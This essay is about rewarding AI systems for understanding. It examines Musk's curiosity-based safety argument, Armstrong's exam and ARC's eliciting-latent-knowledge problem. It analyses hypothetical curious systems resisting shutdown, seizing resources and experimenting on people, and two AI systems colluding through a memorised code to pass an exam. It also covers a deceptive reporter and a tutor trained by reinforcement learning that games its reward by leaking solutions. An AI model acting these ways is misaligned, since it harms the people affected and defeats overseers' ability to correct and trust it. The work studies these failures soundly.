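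This formula ranks the three cases correctly. The picture takes about 64,000 bits to store cell by cell. A system that discovers the rule needs to store only the first row, the 8 bits that identify the rule, and a short program to apply it, so it earns more than 60,000 bits. It earns nothing for the coin tosses and phone numbers because they contain no regularity to find.

However, a trivial discovery can save a lot of space. Suppose a program turns a secret 30-bit key into a million random-looking bits. A system can try all of the roughly one billion keys, find the right one and save almost a million bits, although all it has learned is one arbitrary number. If it can generate its own data, it could set itself such puzzles forever. A system that compresses badly at first also has more room to improve, so a higher total reward doesn't mean that it understands more.

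*Logical depth*, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, measures computing time. An object is deep if the shortest and nearly shortest programs that produce it all take many steps to run. Coin tosses and phone books are shallow because the program can only store and print them. The million bits from the secret key are also shallow if the program that generates them is fast. The picture gets deeper with every row if there is no quicker way to work out later rows than applying the rule repeatedly.

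A post titled *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* asks what people should program an all-powerful machine to maximise. The follow-up, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, proposes

$$g(u)=D(u)-D(u/h),$$

where $u$ describes the universe, $h$ describes humanity when people set the objective, $D(u)$ is the depth of $u$, and $D(u/h)$ is the depth of $u$ for a program that can consult $h$. The score is high if a universe would take a very long time to compute from scratch but much less time to compute from a record of humanity. It therefore favours futures that build on human history.

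Leaving aside what such a machine would do to people, depth describes an object whether or not anybody understands it, so it is not a measure of understanding. A disc that holds the answers to a million hard puzzles may be deep even if nobody ever reads it. No algorithm can calculate depth in general, so a real system would need a proxy, and the simplest one, computing time, would reward slow programs.

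### Observers with limited computing power

An ideal agent that knows the rule and the first row has nothing left to learn about the picture, because it immediately knows all the consequences. Real systems have to work them out, and information gain does not reward them for doing so. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that depend on how much computing an observer can do.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information that an observer can use. Let $M$ be the set of prediction methods available to the observer, and let $u_M$ measure how unpredictable something remains when she uses the best of them. To find how much usable information $X$ provides about $Y$, she calculates

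$$u_M(Y)-u_M(Y\mid X),$$

which is the amount by which seeing $X$ makes $Y$ easier for her to predict. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) illustrates this with encrypted text. For instance, suppose a secret message says whether a ship will sail tomorrow, which an observer otherwise considers equally likely either way. If she can't break the code, the message gives her no usable information, but once somebody decrypts it, it gives her one bit. In Claude Shannon's classical theory of information, computation can't add information in this way. The two theories agree only when the observer can use every possible method.

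A designer could use this measure to reward a system for thinking through a proof or running a simulation. She would first have to choose $Y$, the thing she wants the system to predict. If she chooses phone numbers, the phone book again scores highest.

*Epiplexity*, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, doesn't require her to choose a target. It separates the structure in data from the noise. Consider every program $P$ that runs within a time limit $T$ and assigns probabilities to the data $X$. The best one minimises

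$$|P|+\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the number of bits still needed to record the data with its help. The length of the best program is the epiplexity. What remains is the time-bounded entropy, or noise.

Random data has almost no epiplexity, because the best program treats every outcome as equally likely. A simple repeating pattern has very little, because a short program describes it completely. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure random-number generator has almost no epiplexity for an observer with realistic computing time. A system could therefore earn little reward from the secret-key puzzle if the key were too long to guess.

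Epiplexity can be estimated by training a model on the data and tracking its prediction error, or *loss*. The simplest estimate adds up, over the course of training, how far the loss is above its final level. In one experiment, models were trained to predict what a row of 64 cells in a cellular automaton would look like after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a regular pattern, which the model learned almost at once. Rule 30 produces a pattern that looks like static, and the model made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces travelling shapes, the loss kept falling slowly, so the epiplexity was high.

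*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) suggests using epiplexity to check whether the problems a model sets for itself fall in a "Goldilocks Zone", where they are neither too simple nor too hard to learn from.

As a reward for understanding, epiplexity has two serious weaknesses. One is that the estimate can reward memorisation. A phone book that a model sees only once looks like noise. But if training repeats the book until the model has memorised it, the loss per number falls from about 33 bits to almost zero, and the estimate then counts at least 33,000 bits of structure.

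Finding the law can also reduce the score. In a second experiment with rule 54, models that had to predict the final row directly appeared to learn more and more about the travelling shapes and their collisions, and their epiplexity rose. With enough computing power, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better overall and had much lower epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues think it had probably found the short rule and was applying it.

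De Regt would value knowing the shapes, because it lets someone see what will happen without calculating. A person who understood the picture well would know both the rule and the shapes it produces, but epiplexity measures only the single program that gives the shortest total description. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity for choosing training data, not as a reward. They expect such drops to be rare with natural data.

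They also warn that a model may learn a lot of structure irrelevant to a given task. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) reports a similar result from training image models to maximise an approximation of epiplexity. It proves that two models can get the same score even though one's internal features allow perfect classification and the other's allow classification no better than chance.

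In their experiments, hiding parts of each image from the program that computed the score raised accuracy on a standard image-recognition test from 3.2% to 7.0%. They also tried a different objective that rewarded features this program could predict from the masked parts and the relationships between them. When both models were given the same prediction test, predictions of those features removed 84% of the error, compared with 19% for the more accurate model, but image-recognition accuracy was only 3.3%. The runs were short and accuracy was low throughout, so they are weak evidence about large models, but they do show that features can be predictable without being useful. Vivekananda and colleagues compare the problem to recognising every kind of leaf, bark and branch on a tree without knowing which branches connect to which.

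The table compares the formulas on the three cases. The figures for surprise and information gain assume unlimited computing power. A system with less might still find the picture surprising long after it had seen enough to identify the rule.

| Formula | 1,000 coin tosses | Phone book | Picture drawn by a short rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | About 1,000 bits | About 33,000 bits | At most 8 bits |
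| Information gain | 0 | About 33,000 bits | At most 8 bits |
| Compression progress | 0 | 0 | More than 60,000 bits |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | Grows with each row if there is no shortcut |
| Usable information | 0 about future tosses | About 33 bits for each number the designer asks about | Depends on what the observer can work out |
| Epiplexity | Near 0 | Near 0 if seen once, at least 33,000 bits by the simple estimate if memorised | High for an observer that can't run the rule for long enough, low for one that can |

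### What the formulas leave out

A system can gain information without finding the true explanation, which understanding requires. Suppose it considers only two explanations of the tides, wind and passing ships. Evidence that rules out ships earns it a full bit and leaves it certain that wind causes the tides. The formula measures how far the system narrows down the hypotheses it already has, so somebody else has to check whether the true one is among them.

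Explanations also have a direction that information lacks. A barometer reading gives as much information about the air pressure as the pressure gives about the reading, but the pressure explains the reading and not the reverse. Somebody who understands this knows that moving the needle by hand won't change the weather. An agent that can move the needle will learn this too, but a reward for information gain gives that discovery no more credit than any other bit of information. Viteri and colleagues come closer to Woodward's account, because they judge an agent by whether its evidence could stand in for what it would have observed if it had acted differently.

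Kelp's account also requires a person's reasons to match the way the facts support one another. A system that has memorised a tide table and one that works out the tides from the positions of the sun and moon may make identical predictions. Compression progress would favour the second if its method took up less space than the table, but it would equally favour any other short method that gave the right times. None of the formulas requires the abilities on Hills's list either, such as explaining something in one's own words or following another person's explanation.

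None of the formulas determines which truths are worth understanding either. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines what an agent has learned as the information that its internal state carries about the hidden structure of its environment, but the benchmark's designer has to specify that structure. Someone designing an intrinsic reward could similarly count only information about the answers to the questions in her scope, weighted by their importance. Learning the coin tosses or the phone book would then earn nothing unless she had asked about them. But she would have to write the questions herself, which an intrinsic reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

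## Whether a system that seeks understanding would protect people

Elon Musk argues that a sufficiently curious AI system would keep people alive because it would want to see what they do. He has used this argument to explain the safety strategy of xAI, his AI company, since he launched it in 2023. Written out as premises, it runs:

1. Developers can make an AI system maximally curious.
2. A maximally curious system wants to understand the universe.
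3. A universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.
4. A system that wants to understand the universe will preserve whatever makes it more interesting.
5. Therefore, a maximally curious system will preserve people.

The conclusion promises only survival. Musk also hopes for an age of plenty, which needs a separate argument.

### What Musk has changed

In July 2023, Musk said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. He preferred making an AI curious to programming morality into it, because a programmer would have to choose whose morality to use. Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2023) quotes and criticises these remarks.

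By July 2025, Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, and he wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

Musk gave a fuller version of this argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that to understand the universe, "you have to be curious and you have to exist", so a system with this aim would want intelligence to last and spread. It would also care about humanity, he argued, because it would want to know where humanity is going. He didn't expect people to control a system vastly more intelligent than themselves, and described his goal as making sure that humans are "along for the ride".

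That July, Elon Musk told *The Economist* that superintelligent AI was inevitable, as Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reports. He still called "incredible abundance for all" the most likely outcome, according to MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount*.

In an interview with Walter Isaacson that aired in October 2026, Musk repeated that curiosity and truth-seeking should be an AI system's basic principles. In Huxiu's edited Chinese version, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he compares people under superintelligence to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom we mostly leave alone. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* reports that he also joked, "I hope AI is nice to us."

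Musk's premise that people are interesting has hardly changed in three years. He has become more explicit that people will lose control, and he now proposes other safeguards in addition to curiosity. In February he wanted tools that trace an AI system's mistakes to their source. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* reports that in October he proposed that rival companies test one another's models for a week before release.

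The argument also supports Musk's case for building AI quickly. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) relays a report that Musk told employees in August that AI would inevitably become uncontrollable, so SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had to build it first. Landymore replies that it makes no difference who builds something nobody can control. It could make a difference if the builder sets the system's values before losing control, which Musk told Patel he hoped to do. In that case, his reason for going first depends on whether curiosity is a safe value to set.

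### More interesting than what?

Musk compares Earth with Mars, which he calls "kind of boring" because it has only rocks. Few people would dispute that humanity is more interesting than rocks, but a system that wants as much understanding as possible would compare humanity with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. Alexander asks whether it would prefer intelligent lizard-people, either immediately or after a thousand years of studying humans. The system might also be interested in the wrong part of us. If fingerprints were the least predictable thing about people, it might grow fingers in vats and ignore how anyone lives.

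Musk gave his best reply when Patel put a similar objection to him. He said that most of what spreads through the galaxy will be robots, but that wiping out humanity would free only enough material to make a tiny number of extra ones. The system would lose everything it could have learned from humanity and gain a few more copies of machines it already had. For this reply to work, people have to be more interesting than whatever else the system could do with the small share of resources they use, but they don't have to be the most interesting thing in the universe.

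Zvi Mowshowitz answers in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that the system could make its robots different from one another, and that the next use of humanity's resources might then be very interesting.

An invented example shows two other ways in which Musk's reply can fail. Suppose humanity would yield 100 discoveries a century if left in place, and the resources it uses would yield 10 if the system used them for something else. The system would keep humanity at first, but discoveries become rarer as it learns, just as a second reading from an instrument yields less information than the first. Once humanity yields fewer than 10 a century, the system would make more discoveries by using those resources for something else.

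The system may also find a way to study people with fewer resources. Suppose a simulation yields 95 of the 100 discoveries with a tenth of the resources. The other nine-tenths yield 9 more elsewhere, for a total of 104. The system then replaces humanity with the simulation, even though people are still very interesting. Alexander similarly thinks a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run many rough simulations.

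A defender can reply that no simulation would capture everything about eight billion people, and that a careful system would hesitate to destroy something it could never recover. This is a good reason to delay, but it protects people permanently only if the system always expects to learn more from the people themselves than from anything else it could do with their resources.

### Being studied

Even a system that finds people endlessly interesting may treat them badly. Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly as a result. A curious system might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

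When Patel pointed out that people who study the universe aren't trying to spread chimpanzees across it, Musk offered chimpanzee reserves as a counterexample, saying that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but had chosen to protect them. This shows that a more powerful species can leave a weaker one alone, but not that curiosity is the reason. Some people protect chimpanzees because they care about them, and people have also used chimpanzees in medical experiments. A system that wanted only to understand would share the experimenters' curiosity but not the concern that leads some people to protect chimpanzees.

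A defender of this objective might say that interfering with people spoils the evidence about them. A historian who wants to know how a society develops learns little by locking everyone in cages. This gives the system a reason to watch some people from a distance, but only as long as its questions concern undisturbed societies.

Other questions require interference, because the surest way to answer one of Woodward's what-if questions is often to change something and observe the result. To learn how people respond to famine, a system could cause one instead of waiting for one to occur. Human researchers face the same temptation, but rules about consent restrain them. Those rules are based on concern for the subjects' welfare and freedom, and an instruction to understand the universe includes neither concern.

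### Reasons to acquire resources

A system with an unlimited desire for knowledge can always use another telescope, computer or power station to help answer more questions, so it has a reason to keep building them even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. Alexander jokes that a curious superintelligence would end up taking the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

If, as Musk assumes, you have to exist in order to understand, then a system that expects to do much of the understanding itself has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which protected its code, is a simple case. AI safety researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that systems with very different final goals will have reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Mowshowitz complains that Musk hasn't explained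 why a system that wants to understand would avoid this problem.

Musk's point about the small number of extra robots gives some reason to think people would be safe, but only while the system values humanity's information more than the resources. Even a small gain can motivate a system whose objective has no upper limit.

Limiting the goal helps somewhat. If the designer fixes the scope, the system can't raise its score by inventing new questions. A bigger computer could still raise its score by increasing its confidence in an answer from 99% to 99.9%. The designer can stop giving credit for confidence above 95%, but a system that is unsure whether it has reached 95% still has a reason to check. Limiting the energy and computing time the system may use is more direct. That limit has to include resources it gets other people to spend, or the system could stay within its budget by persuading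 a government to build a particle accelerator.

### Making the world easier to understand

A system can close the gap between what it knows and what there is to know by learning more or by reducing what there is to know. Alexander imagines a system whose goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. During training it explores the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune, and appears admirably curious. Once it is powerful enough, it empties the solar system so that it can be certain it knows everything there. Another imagined system is curious only about things that already exist, and forbids people to have children because they would make the world more complicated. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Musk's question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

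An ordinary score can produce this behaviour. Suppose ten people are about to walk along a beach, and each is equally likely to take any of eight paths. The system is uncertain by $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits about each walker, or 30 bits in all. It could study their habits and narrow each walker's choice to two equally likely paths, which would leave 10 bits of uncertainty. It could also close the beach, which would leave none. A system rewarded for leaving as little uncertainty as possible would therefore close the beach.

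Rewarding information gain reverses the ranking, because the system learns nothing about the walkers by closing the beach but gains 20 bits by studying them. But a system rewarded for gaining information may make the world more complicated. It could give each walker a random ticket numbered from 1 to 1,000 and then read the numbers, gaining about 100 more bits. Alexander likewise worries that a system that valued complexity might replace people with random noise.

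A designer must fix the questions and also prevent the system from influencing the answers. She could ask where the walkers would have gone if the system had done nothing, but nobody can observe this once the system has acted. It is safer to grade the system on records made before it could influence anything.

### Whether training would produce curiosity

These objections assume that a developer could give a system the goal Musk describes, which Alexander doubts. Training rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest, but many different goals can produce the behaviour it rewards. The system that explores Guatemala would pass every test of curiosity its developers set until it had the power to empty the solar system. Alexander says this problem is no worse for xAI than for other companies, but that developers can practise on today's systems by training them to follow orders. A system that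 obeys can also stop when told to, whereas one built only to be curious may not.

Musk partly answered Patel by saying that "reality is the best verifier," since a rocket with a design error will blow up whatever its designer claims. This works for questions an experiment can settle. Patel replied that a system could be right about physics and still deceive people about what it had done. He also pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so being good at finding the truth doesn't ensure good aims. Musk answered that scientists trapped under such a regime don't necessarily believe in it. Even if that is true, their work strengthened those governments.

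Musk also says that forcing an AI system to lie or to hold contradictory beliefs could drive it to do terrible things. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Its orders were to take the astronauts to an alien monolith without letting them know about it, and it decided to deliver them dead. Mowshowitz draws a different lesson, that the computer followed its instructions literally instead of doing what their authors wanted. On that reading, an instruction to understand the universe could go wrong in the same way.

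In 2023, Musk had another reason for avoiding programmed morality. He feared that a system trained to be good could easily flip into its opposite, a problem known as the Waluigi effect. Alexander finds little evidence for the effect. He adds that if it were real, a system trained to be curious could also flip and replace interesting cities with boring moon dust.

Musk admits that his argument is about probabilities. He told Patel that trying to give the system this goal is better than not trying. Giving it this goal may well be better than giving it no goal, but it doesn't follow that this is better than training it to accept correction.

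### Is "understand reality" well defined?

Some people prefer understanding to human values as a goal for AI systems because people disagree about values, while reality is the same for everyone. This argument has some merit. Once someone has chosen a question about the tides and a scoring rule, the actual tides determine how well a prediction scores, regardless of what anyone prefers. Nothing comparable settles whether a society should prefer freedom or security.

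But this defines accuracy only on a chosen question, and understanding reality takes more than that. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Someone also has to decide how much each question matters, or the system may spend its time on questions about grains of sand. "Interesting" is even harder to define, because people's curiosity depends on what they care about. Most people would rather hear why two friends have fallen out than learn how many electrons a carbon atom has, although the second fact explains far more. A designer who wants a system to be curious about what matters to people therefore has to specify what that is, which is the problem she hoped to avoid.

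Mowshowitz observes that the goal of understanding the universe requires humans only if humans, rather than just any mind, must understand it. Musk's argument would be stronger if he specified human understanding, because the system would then need living people who could learn. It might still decide what they learned and how they lived.

### Understanding as one goal among three

David Shapiro, who writes about AI, proposes three "heuristic imperatives" for AI systems: to reduce suffering, to increase prosperity and to increase understanding. Each is meant to restrain the others. A system designed only to reduce suffering might end all life, but that would destroy prosperity and leave fewer minds to understand anything. A system designed only to increase understanding might run cruel experiments, which would conflict with the aim of reducing suffering.

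Shapiro intends the imperatives to guide a system's judgement and gives no formula for combining them. Someone building or testing the system still needs to know which action it should take when the imperatives conflict. The table shows invented scores for three projects, where a positive number is an improvement.

| Project | Reducing suffering | Prosperity | Understanding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
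| A painful medical experiment | −2 | +1 | +6 | 5 |
| A free clinic paid for by taxes | +3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| A new school | +1 | +1 | +2 | 4 |

The imperatives don't determine what the system does, because they are consistent with three rules that lead to different choices. If the system adds the scores, it runs the experiment. If it always puts reducing suffering first, it opens the clinic. If it isn't allowed to make anything worse on any of the three counts, it can only build the school.

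The rule that nothing may get worse protects people best in this example, but almost every large project makes somebody worse off in some respect, so a system that followed the rule strictly would do very little. A designer could relax it by setting a limit on suffering that no gain in understanding can justify exceeding, but choosing that limit is the kind of moral choice Musk wanted to avoid. The list also leaves out freedom, so a system could score well on all three items by keeping people comfortable, rich and well taught in a place they weren't allowed to leave.

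### Understanding without acting

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and his colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2025. Their *Scientist AI* would explain observations without pursuing goals in the world. It has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data and judges how probable each is. The other answers questions by combining what the theories predict. If a theory with probability 0.7 gives a flood a 90% chance, and its only rival gives it 20%, the answer is

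$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69.$$

Keeping the rival theory in the calculation makes the system less likely to be overconfident when the evidence is weak.

If training grades such a system only on how well it explains the data, and never on what happens after it answers, the system would have no reason to close the beach. For the same reason, it shouldn't try to acquire more telescopes or resist being switched off. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before another AI system acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

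Unlike Musk's proposal, this one doesn't depend on the system finding people interesting to keep them safe. But no computer can weigh every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the calculation, and its errors may be worst in unfamiliar situations, where a guardrail is most needed. Somebody also has to define harm and decide how much risk is too much.

People could also turn the system into an agent. A program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, and then carries out the answer, pursues that goal even if the system itself has no goals. Predictions can also change events. If the system announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A developer who rewarded the system for such successes would encourage it to choose forecasts for their effects. To prevent this, developers would have to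 exclude from training any outcomes that the system's answers had influenced, and someone would have to check that they had done so.

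## Rewarding a system for what a person understands

When the recipient is a person, the reward has to depend on something she says or does. The simplest option is to reward the system for making her beliefs more accurate. Before and after talking to the system, she states how probable she thinks a claim is. Once the truth is known, a formula called a *scoring rule* grades both probabilities, and the system's reward is the improvement in her score.

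The Brier score, a common scoring rule, penalizes a stated probability $p$ by $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a walker gives a probability of 0.5 to the true claim that the tide will cut her off if she sets out at three. Her penalty is $(0.5-1)^2=0.25$. If the system raises her probability to 0.8, her penalty falls to $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$, and the system's reward is the difference, 0.21.

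The Brier score gives people a reason to state what they believe. If somebody thinks a claim has probability $q$ but states $p$, her expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. The same formula discourages the system from exaggerating. If the system is itself 80% sure of the claim, it expects a penalty of 0.16 when it brings the walker to 0.8, and 0.20 when it talks her into certainty.

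However, the score doesn't depend on how she reached 0.8. The system earns 0.21 whether it says "the water will cut you off, trust me" and she does, or spends ten minutes explaining how the channel fills and leaves her equally confident. Since the assertion is quicker, any penalty for time will make it the better choice. Other scoring rules have the same weakness. The logarithmic rule, for example, sets the penalty for a true claim at $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which falls from 1 to about 0.32 here, whatever the walker's reasons.

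A designer could score more claims, because a lesson also helps the walker judge claims the system never mentioned. Suppose she scores 20 true claims about the bay, and a lesson raises the walker's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 on each. The system earns $20\times0.16=3.2$ for the lesson, far more than for one assertion. But if it instead asserts all 20 claims, and the walker remembers and trusts them all, it earns $20\times0.21=4.2$. To favour the lesson, the designer needs to score more claims than anyone could memorise.

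### Armstrong's exam

Stuart Armstrong's *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017) proposes such a test. Armstrong wanted an AI system to give people genuine understanding, because true statements can be misleading or incomprehensible. A system might truthfully say that a plan will reduce cancer without saying that this is because everyone will be dead. It might also accurately predict the ratios of obscure proteins, which would mean nothing to a layperson and little to an expert.

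The exam uses two AI systems that start with the same beliefs about a subject:

1. The designer chooses a vast number of yes-or-no questions. Given the two systems' initial beliefs, each answer is about as likely to be yes as no.
2. The first AI receives new evidence, updates its beliefs and teaches the person what it has learned.
3. Somebody draws one question at random. The first AI doesn't know the question in advance and can't advise the person once it is drawn.
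4. The second AI, which hasn't seen the new evidence, rewrites the question in terms the person is likely to understand.
5. The person answers, and both systems earn a reward if she is right.

Holding an exam after every conversation would be tedious, so Armstrong would hold surprise exams at random. The first AI would then have to teach properly every time. Each of the other rules blocks a way of passing without teaching.

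| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The list of questions is vast | The first AI teaches the person a list of answers |
| The first AI can't communicate after the draw | It tells her the answer |
| The second AI hasn't seen the new evidence | It gives away the answer while rewriting the question |
| The second AI never sees, hears or questions the person | It finds out what the first AI taught her, works out the answer and tells her |
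| The list includes the negation of every question | The first AI tells her always to answer "no" |

A short calculation shows why rote learning fails. If the person memorises $m$ answers from a list of $N$ and guesses the rest, her chance of answering correctly is

$$\frac{m}{N}+\frac12\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)=\frac12+\frac{m}{2N}.$$

If a person memorises 1,000 answers out of 1,000,000 and guesses the rest, her chance of passing rises from 50% to only 50.05%. If she also realises that each answer tells her the answer to the negated question, it rises to 50.1%. If an explanation lets her work out four answers in five and she guesses the rest, it rises to 90%, however long the list is. A single exam is weak evidence of understanding, because a guesser passes half the time, but over many exams the first AI earns much more by explaining than by giving her answers to memorise.

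Armstrong claims only that passing the exam is a necessary part of understanding. Someone could pass by applying a formula she can't explain, which Hills and de Regt wouldn't count as understanding. The exam is also limited to questions that the designer can define formally. If the designer has a good definition of "people have cancer" but not of "people are alive", the exam won't detect that a person has misunderstood the plan that kills everyone.

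### Passing without understanding

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested how the two systems could cheat. The first AI compresses its advice into a short code and has the person store it in a *memory palace*, an imagined building where people place vivid objects as memory aids. The second AI then rewrites the question about proteins as "Is the third object in the memory palace a warm color?" The person can answer correctly without learning anything about proteins.

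Armstrong replied that the second AI gets no information from the person. The commenter pointed out that it doesn't need any if it has the first AI's method of storing the code. Armstrong accepted that the trick could work if the person was able and willing to use a memory palace and did better with it than with real understanding. He called the trick brittle because both systems must have the exact sequence of objects, and suggested making them less certain about each other. He didn't know whether memorised data would still beat something like understanding when there were more than a billion questions.

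A longer list protects less well against this trick than against rote learning, because the length of the code depends on how much new evidence the first AI has, not on how many questions someone could ask about it. If that evidence amounts to 20 yes-or-no measurements, 20 objects can store it all. The hard part for the person is then combining the objects to answer a difficult question. A designer could disrupt the code by using a second AI that was never trained with the first, or by asking the person to explain her answer to an examiner who doesn't know the code.

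Another commenter doubted that suitable questions exist. A program can easily generate millions of questions such as whether the 2,356th quantity in a simulation will exceed some value at a certain time, but it is hard to see how anybody could rewrite them in terms a person would understand. The exam seems more practical for subjects with a simple underlying pattern, such as the tides, where a program can vary the date, the place and the weather.

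The same commenter assumed that something else would stop the AI from altering the person's mind in some terrible way. The exam provides no such protection, because its reward depends only on her answers. A system that frightened her into studying all night would earn more if her answers improved. Armstrong also asks whether an AI should allow for people's biases by telling them something inaccurate that leaves them with a more accurate impression. The exam would reward this whenever it worked. Zhu and colleagues warn that personalisation may turn into persuasion or surveillance, and an AI preparing one person for an exam has a reason to learn a great deal about her.

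A designer needs to limit the teaching method as well as reward the result. She could forbid false statements, cap the length of lessons, let the person stop at any time and have someone else review the conversations. None of these prevents the system from subtly changing what the person values, and an exam about facts wouldn't detect that change.

### When nobody can mark the answers

Scoring rules and exams both require somebody to know the right answers eventually, but people most want help with questions where nobody does. Two proposals from AI alignment research try to extend human judgement to those questions.

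Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, has explained a method called *imitative generalisation*. Normally, developers train a neural network on questions that people can answer and hope it will also do well on those they can't. In imitative generalisation, the computer instead searches for a set of notes, $z$, that would help people answer both kinds of question. It looks for the notes that maximise

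$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_i\log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z).$$

The first term measures how plausible people find the notes. The second measures how well people who use the notes predict the known answers $y_i$ to questions $x_i$. People then use the best notes to answer new questions, and developers train a model to imitate their answers.

Suppose engineers want to predict a harbour's water levels in storms but have good records only for calm weather. A neural network might learn that the water is high when many boats are moored, a pattern that could disappear in a storm. People would find notes that recommended counting boats much less plausible than notes about the moon and the wind. If the boat notes seem 1,000 times less plausible, they score about 10 bits lower in the first term and would have to predict the calm-weather records at least 10 bits better to score higher overall.

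This makes human understanding part of the search, because notes that people can't follow won't help them predict anything. But more data can outweigh people's judgement. If the boat notes gain 5 bits over one year of records, they will gain 15 over three similar years, enough to outweigh that judgement. Useful notes might also be too long for anyone to read, so people would need AI assistance to judge them. A search powerful enough to find good notes might also produce false ones that people find unusually convincing. And a person can follow notes correctly without understanding why they work.

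The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has studied a related problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*. ARC imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have inferred the theft in order to predict the image, but people who see the image will think the diamond is safe. ARC asks how to train a *reporter*, a second model that reads the first one's internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?"

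The obvious method is to reward the reporter for correct answers in cases where people know what happened. However, two different reporters would earn full reward. One translates what the first model knows into ordinary language. The other reports what a person would believe after seeing the camera image. Their answers match whenever people are right, so the training data can't distinguish them. When the camera image misleads people, the first reporter says that the diamond is gone and the second says that it is safe.

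Adding more human-labelled examples doesn't solve this, because people can correctly label only the cases they understand. A designer could stage thefts and train on those, but the second reporter might learn what a better-informed person would believe and still fail on a trick nobody had thought of. ARC considered several ways of favouring the honest reporter, such as penalising complicated reporters, and described cases in which each might fail.

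The same problem affects a tutor whose reward comes from human examiners. If the examiners share a mistaken belief, the tutor gets more reward for teaching the mistake than for correcting it. So far, researchers training tutors have mostly avoided this by using school mathematics, where the answers are known.

### Tutors trained on simulated students

Training a tutor by trial and reward takes thousands of conversations, which would be slow and expensive with real pupils. So most experiments use a *simulated student*, a language model that plays the learner.

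Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor, based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, with 10,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, the tutor held eight conversations of up to 16 turns with a student played by Llama-3.1-8B. In about half of the conversations the student began with an attempt at the problem, and in the rest the tutor spoke first. The student then answered the same problem several times. The reward was

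$$r=r_{\text{sol}}+\lambda(r_{\text{ped}}-1),$$

where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of those answers that were correct. The term $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if a judging model finds in repeated checks that the tutor helped properly and didn't reveal the solution, and 0 if any check fails. The designer chooses the penalty $\lambda$.

Suppose patient guidance gets the student to 80% correct, while revealing the answer gets the student to 100%. Guidance earns 0.8 and revealing earns $1-\lambda$, so the reward favors revealing the answer if the penalty $\lambda$ is below 0.2.

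The table shows the results on 500 new problems. A different model judged whether the tutor had leaked the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
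| Trained with λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained with λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Trained for the judges' approval only | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a commercial tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten conversations, even when instructed not to. It also used fragments of the answer in questions such as "2+3=?". A moderate penalty removed most of the leaks and kept much of the gain. The figures don't change smoothly with the penalty, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

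This reward doesn't measure most of what a pupil needs from a lesson. The student model answers the problem it has just discussed, with the conversation still in its context, and its network doesn't change. A pupil could do the same by copying from her notes. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that real learning would show up in a later test on related problems, that they used only one student model, and that they haven't tested the tutor with real students.

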